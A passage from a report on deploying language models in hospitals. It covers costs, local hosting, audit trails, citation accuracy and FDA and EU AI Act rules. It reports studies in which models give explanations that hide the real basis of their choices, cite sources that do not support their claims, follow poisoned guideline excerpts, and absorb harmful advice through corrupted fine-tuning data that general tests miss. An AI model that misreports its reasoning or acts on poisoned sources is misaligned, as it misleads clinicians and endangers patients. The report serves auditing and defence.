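Adopting a new guideline also costs more with a fine-tuned model, because staff have to find and rewrite every training example that contains the old advice before they retrain the model. Indexing the new document for retrieval costs a few cents.

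### Delay and web verification

Extra calls also take time, depending on whether they can run in parallel. Ten independent samples can, so together they take about as long as the slowest one. Self-review can start only after the draft is finished, and each further round can start only after the previous one.

*PHO-Agents* reports the measured speed and cost of a system in which several model-based agents discuss a patient's likely outcome. The system made seven to nine calls per patient and usually finished within a minute. It cost only 1.2 to 1.4 cents per patient because the prompts totalled less than 15,000 tokens. A minute may be acceptable for a prediction that staff read later, but it is a long wait for a doctor with a patient in the room.

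MedROAD V2 is an electronic record system with an AI assistant. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, which describes its successor, reports that requiring a web search to verify clinical content cut V2's hallucinations from about 10% to about 3%, but responses took three to five times as long. Invented citations fell the most, by 85% to 95%. Outdated information and errors in guideline details fell by 60% to 70%, and drug dosing errors by 50% to 60%.

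These are approximate figures from the system's own developer, and the physicians evaluated V2 on only 50 cases. The successor, MedROAD V3, has no web search, and its developer warns against assuming that it shares the 3% rate. V3 takes an estimated 1.8 seconds to generate a short summary, so a three- to fivefold increase would bring that to between 5.4 and 9 seconds.

Search is cheap. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the cost of the tokens they return. If the V2 percentages are shares of answers and each answer needs one search, 100 answers would cost $1 in search fees and contain seven fewer hallucinations, or about 14 cents per hallucination avoided before token costs. For most clinical uses, the delay would be a greater drawback than the cost.

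### Estimates from a large hospital

In *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle*, Burns, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated what commercial models would cost the University of Michigan's hospital system. The university already used its own smaller models for four billing tasks, and the team calculated the charges if GPT models processed the same number of notes. The yearly total ranged from about $115,000 with GPT-4.1-nano, at the discounted price for work that can wait, to $4.6 million with GPT-4.1.

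About 90% of the higher figure came from assigning diagnosis codes. The system processed each day's 2,200 notes once for each of 1,000 groups of codes, which would mean 2.2 million calls a day. Burns and colleagues suggest sorting the notes by specialty first, so that each goes only to the relevant models. A hospital could probably save more by removing unnecessary calls than by negotiating a lower price per token.

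The team also compared GPT-4 with two of the university's trained models, which look for signs of kidney disease and heart failure in notes:

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease, 2,009 notes | Local trained model | 95.1% | 2 minutes |
| Kidney disease, 2,009 notes | GPT-4 | 89.0% | 4 hours |
| Heart failure, 1,891 notes | Local trained model | 94.7% | 2 minutes |
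| Heart failure, 1,891 notes | GPT-4 | 75.4% | 6 hours |

The trained models were faster and more accurate, but they can only choose a label, so they could not write a discharge summary or answer a patient's question. Their training used about 150,000 and 95,000 notes that billing staff had already coded, so the university did not have to pay clinicians to label them. Few hospitals have a similar archive of reliable answers for free-text tasks.

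### When records cannot leave the hospital

A ban on sending records outside the hospital rules out most commercial services, though some hospitals allow a private cloud. Michigan ran GPT-4 in a secure cloud under its own contract, but its information security team still limited the study to 3,000 notes. A hospital that only needs to keep data in a particular region may be able to pay for regional processing, which adds 10% to the price of OpenAI's newer models.

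Otherwise the hospital has to run an open-weight model on its own hardware. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 gigabytes of memory just to hold its parameters. Two graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each can hold it, with a little room for prompts. A 14-billion-parameter model, the size Liu and colleagues used to review prescriptions on their hospital's server, needs about 28 gigabytes.

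*Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* tested Llama 3 70B on two rented processors that cost less than $3 an hour. Each prediction took under two seconds, so the researchers estimated its cost at less than 0.17 cents. That figure assumes the processors are always busy. Renting them all year would cost about $26,000, or 7 cents per prediction at 1,000 predictions a day. The test required only a few words of output, and a full clinical note would take longer to generate.

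Records leave the hospital when it rents processors, but owning the hardware costs more. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* reports that local models reduce usage charges but shift spending to hardware, maintenance and technical staff. Burns and colleagues estimate that a suitable server costs more than $200,000 and that one specialist costs more than $100,000 a year in payroll. If the server lasts five years and needs half of one specialist's time, the yearly cost is about $90,000, or 25 cents per question at 1,000 questions a day and 2.5 cents at 10,000.

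Local hosting also changes the break-even calculation. The hospital pays for the server whether prompts are long or short, so removing 40,960 tokens from each prompt saves time and electricity but no usage fees. The hospital saves more only if shorter prompts let it avoid buying a second server. If the first server has spare capacity, fine-tuning may never pay for itself through lower running costs.

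## What can be audited and what must be revalidated

When a system gives a wrong answer, the hospital has to find the cause, fix it and check that the fix has not broken anything else. A system is auditable if its operator can trace an answer to the text or data it came from, reconstruct the system that gave it, and show what a later change altered. Answers from training-free methods are often easier to trace, but a tuned model on the hospital's own server can be easier to reconstruct.

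### Following one wrong dose

Suppose an assistant recommends enoxaparin, a blood thinner, at 1 mg per kilogram twice a day for a patient with severe kidney disease. The US label recommends that dose only once a day for such patients.

If the system relies on a prompt alone, an auditor can read every word the model received. Suppose the model wrongly reports twice-daily enoxaparin. An example note with that dose in the standing instructions would be a likely source, and the auditor could delete it and run the case again. If the prompt contains nothing about the dose, the model drew it from its parameters, and the auditor can't trace it further.

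With retrieval, the auditor can also read the retrieved passages. The label's section on kidney disease may be missing from them, or the model may have failed to use it. The model doesn't necessarily use every passage in the prompt, so to test whether it used one, the auditor has to remove that passage and see whether the answer changes.

With self-review, the saved drafts show whether a wrong dose was in the first version or appeared during revision. The critique might include the line "dose checked against kidney function", but that doesn't prove the model checked it.

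Errors are hardest to trace when they come from tuned parameters. The auditor can search the training examples for enoxaparin and may find several with twice-daily dosing, all correct for patients with healthy kidneys. Running the base model on the same case would show whether the error was there before fine-tuning, but not which example caused it. The hospital could look for that example by retraining the model without each one in turn. At the $56 per run estimated earlier, this would cost about $25,000 for 450 examples and could still miss an error that several examples caused together.

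| Part | Tracing an answer | Reconstructing the system | Showing what a change altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Shows all the text supplied, but not facts from the model's memory | Save the full prompt and settings | Any answer may change |
| Retrieval | Shows which passages the model received, but not which it used | Also save the passages | Only questions that now get different passages need a rerun |
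| Self-review | Shows when an error appeared, but not why | Save every draft and critique | Any answer may change |
| Tuned parameters | Examples are searchable, but nothing links them to an answer | Keep the adapter and the base model | Any answer may change |

### Citations that do not support the claim

People often call retrieval auditable because it can cite its sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that a reader also needs to know whether each source exists, supports the specific claim, and suits the intended use. In the enoxaparin case, the citation could link to the real label, which supports the twice-daily dose in general, but that dose is wrong for this patient.

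In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a system called SourceCheckup to check whether models' cited sources supported their statements. They tested seven models on 800 common medical questions and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses lacked full support from the sources they cited, and some sources contradicted them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one. Doctors' independent assessments supported these findings.

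The two GPT-4o figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain responses. If they occurred independently, about 83% of responses with five statements would contain at least one unsupported statement. An auditor should therefore sample many whole answers, because a few well-supported ones are weak evidence about the rest.

The problem has continued in newer tests. DeepTRACE, a general audit of AI search tools, used 303 queries. According to *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors*, between about a quarter and nearly half of claims in search modes lacked support, as did 97.5% of claims from one tool that writes long research reports. The queries were not clinical, so the results are weak evidence about a hospital system that searches a small set of guidelines.

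Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a test in which three models from 2026 wrote 270 cardiology reviews with web search on. The researchers compared all 8,050 references with PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Only 0.6% of the errors were complete fabrications. In 77% of the errors, a valid PubMed number led to a different article, so a reader who checked only that the link worked would have missed the mistake.

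This test counted faulty references, not unsupported statements, so its percentages are not comparable with those of Wu and colleagues. Faulty references are also easier to catch, because checking whether an article supports a particular sentence takes more judgement. In a sample of 270 references, an automated chain-of-verification method found 60 of the 62 faulty ones and wrongly flagged about three of the 208 sound ones.

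Few medical studies do that check. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, by Zhao, Miao and colleagues, reviewed 157 studies of retrieval in healthcare. Only 22 verified the evidence in fine detail, 47 tested the search separately from the final answer, and 17 tested a system in a clinical workflow, prospectively or after deployment.

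Retrieval therefore makes an answer easier to check but does not guarantee that the sources support it. It still has an advantage over a tuned model without sources, because a doctor can open the drug label and look for the dose. This advantage is greatest when software selects the document by a fixed rule, as the prescription-review system did with drug codes, and shows the exact passage beside the claim.

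### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

A model writes an explanation in the same way as any other text, so the explanation may not accurately record how the model reached its answer. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced that answer. Steps written beforehand can influence it, but they may leave out whatever mattered most.

In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 500 patient cases, each with two versions of a guideline excerpt, one authentic and one with a single misleading change. Each model had to choose the more trustworthy version and explain why.

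The order of the excerpts had a large effect on the models' choices. They chose the first one 72.7% of the time. They were right in 82.3% of cases when the authentic version came first, but in only 36.7% when it came second. Yet they gave order as the reason for only 17.6% of their wrong choices. In 67.2% of the wrong choices, they described the two versions as equivalent, even though some of the altered versions lacked a safety warning or gave a different dose.

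Some of those explanations may have been sincere in a limited sense, because a model that had missed the difference between the versions might treat them as equivalent and pick the first by default. But the explanations still left out the order of the versions, which decided the choice, so an auditor who read only them would not have discovered how much order mattered.

A better test is to change the input. In the enoxaparin case, the auditor could replace the patient's kidney results with normal ones and run the system several times with each version. If the recommended dose stays the same, the model is probably not using the kidney results, even if its reasoning mentions them.

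### Keeping a system that can be rerun

Such a test works only if the hospital can still run the system that made the error. A company that hosts a model may change it while the hospital's prompt stays the same. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* lists related limitations: companies update models rapidly, and their web interfaces hide the system prompt and don't let researchers control the temperature.

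Some companies offer dated versions of their models, which customers can use to rerun old cases until the company withdraws those versions. After OpenAI shuts down GPT-4.1 in January 2027, most customers will not be able to rerun old cases on it, even if they saved their prompts.

A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own server can store the base model and every adapter it has used, then load the version that was running on a given day. An untuned open-weight model on that server is just as easy to preserve, because preservation depends on holding the parameters rather than training them. A tuned model on a company's server is harder for the hospital to preserve.

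A model with fixed parameters may still not reproduce its output word for word. A processor can add numbers in a different order depending on its workload, and the rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses. An exact rerun therefore also requires the same software, hardware settings and random seed.

For each answer, the hospital should save:

- the full prompt, including the patient data and retrieved passages
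- the versions of the model, the adapter and the search software
- the temperature and random seed
- every draft, critique and checker warning, as well as the final answer

Prompt logs take up little storage. A retrieval prompt of 41,460 tokens takes up about 166 kilobytes, so logging 1,000 such prompts a day would require about 60 gigabytes a year. Because these logs contain patient data, they need the same protection as the medical record.

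### Testing a change

A hospital can find out what a change altered by running the old and new versions on the same cases and comparing the answers. The Mayo Clinic's results suggest that it should count new errors as well as corrected ones.

The number of cases limits what the test can rule out. If reviewers find no new serious errors in n independent cases, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about

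3 / n

With 300 cases, the limit is 1%. At 1,000 questions a day, that could still mean ten new serious errors a day, so the hospital also needs to monitor the system after release.

Document updates are the easiest changes to test. When the hospital adds a new enoxaparin label, it can repeat the search for last month's questions without running the language model. If 200 of 30,000 questions now retrieve different passages, only those 200 need new answers, which would cost about $17 at the earlier estimate of 8.4 cents each. The other answers should not change, because the model would receive the same text. If the hospital replaces the embedding model, it has to rebuild the index and test every kind of question again, because vectors from different embedding models are not comparable.

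A new prompt or training run can affect any answer, as the earlier experiments with an equity instruction and invented place names showed. A hospital that adds an instruction or training example about enoxaparin must therefore also test the model on questions about other topics.

### Corrupted documents and training data

Document collections and training data can both contain harmful changes, whether deliberate or accidental. The model offers limited protection against a corrupted document. Omar and colleagues made models choose between two near-identical versions of a guideline, one of them altered. The models chose the altered version 40.6% of the time, and 54.2% of the time when the change was a wrong dose. They chose it only 11.9% of the time when it was labelled as archived, which supports the earlier advice to date every passage. Because the test forced this choice, it does not show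 how often the models would follow a corrupted document in ordinary use.

A hospital can detect changes to its guideline documents without relying on the model. It can compare each guideline with the copy on the issuing body's website and store a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which changes if anyone edits the file. If a document fails the check, staff can remove it and use the logs to find every answer that drew on it.

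Corrupted training data is harder to detect once training is over. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples with harmful medical advice. The models' advice on the targeted subjects became much worse, but their scores on general medical tests did not reliably reveal the problem. Across nine comparisons of GPT-4o trained on clean and corrupted examples, the corrupted version scored from 6.5 percentage points lower to 2.7 points higher than the clean one.

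Llama 3.3 70B adapters tended to contain larger values when trained on corrupted examples. But Yang and colleagues compared adapters trained on 0%, 50% and 100% corrupted examples, so a small amount of bad data might not cause a visible difference. To check for larger values, a hospital also needs access to the adapter, which hosted tuning services may not provide.

It is better to check the examples before training and record who wrote and approved each one. Deleting a bad example after training does not remove its effect from the model, so the hospital has to go back to an earlier adapter or train a new one, then test it.

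### US rules on decision support

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains which tools fall outside that definition. A tool must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
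2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion makes traceability legally important. The FDA recommends identifying sources (for example, by a guideline's date or version), pointing out missing patient information, and describing in plain language how the developer built and tested the software. Machine learning is acceptable, but a fine-tuned model that answers without retrieving documents cannot trace a particular dose to a source. Retrieval fits the recommendations better, provided its citations support the claims.

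The enoxaparin assistant might qualify if it compared the patient's record with the current label and displayed both. It gives only one dose, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. The assistant would probably not qualify if doctors used it for urgent decisions, because they would not have time to review its reasoning. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients meets the definition of a device, although under other policies the FDA may choose not to enforce the requirements. This could apply to a system like the Mayo Clinic's, which answers patients' questions after surgery.

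Separate transparency rules cover electronic record software. From 1 January 2025, the US health department's HTI-1 rule required developers of certified systems to give users details of the predictive tools they supplied, including their training data and test results. In December 2025, the department proposed removing these "model card" requirements in a rule called HTI-5. Whatever the federal rules, a hospital can require this information in its contract with the developer.

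### Planned changes to medical devices

If the software is a device, its manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the plan to submit, which covers the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the application for the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

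A plan might let a manufacturer retrain a model every three months and release each version that makes no new serious dosing errors on a fixed set of 300 cases. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) describes plans as covering data management, retraining, performance evaluation and updates. A manufacturer could reasonably propose changes to prompts or documents in the same way.

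Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a device cleared through the common 510(k) route still needs a new submission for a change outside the plan if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or greatly alters the intended use. This test depends on the effect of the change, so a one-line prompt edit could require a submission while a minor training run might not.

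### EU rules on modified systems

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. The EU has postponed these requirements. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, they will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. The EU's separate medical device regulation already applies.

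Under the AI Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A hospital can become a system's legal provider and take over the provider's duties if it makes such a change to a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A prompt that turns a general chatbot into a dosing adviser could therefore have greater legal consequences than a training run that only changes the layout of notes.

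The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets out what the original provider must then supply, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the provider does not have to supply any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignores such a restriction could take on a provider's duties without the documents it needs to meet them.

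The Act's rules for general-purpose models have also applied since 2 August 2025. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies such a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If that amount is unknown, the lowest threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

A common estimate of training computation is

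operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 450 examples of 250 tokens for 20 epochs would take about 9.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 1/35,000 of that threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning will therefore not make a hospital a provider of a general-purpose model, though it could still count as a substantial modification of a high-risk system.

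Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act treats prompts, documents and training runs as separate legal categories. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to some typical changes. For the AI Act, it uses the high-risk rules as they will apply to medical devices from August 2028.

| Change | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing an old guideline with the new edition, as planned | No new submission if an authorised plan covers it; a non-device tool should show the new date | Not a substantial modification if the original assessment covered it |
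| Adding a prompt that makes a note-writing tool recommend doses | The tool may become a device, depending on the four criteria | The tool may become high-risk, with the hospital as its provider |
| Retraining a device within an approved plan | No new submission if the model passes the plan's tests | Not a substantial modification if the original assessment covered it |
| Retraining a device outside any plan | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Substantial modification if it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose |
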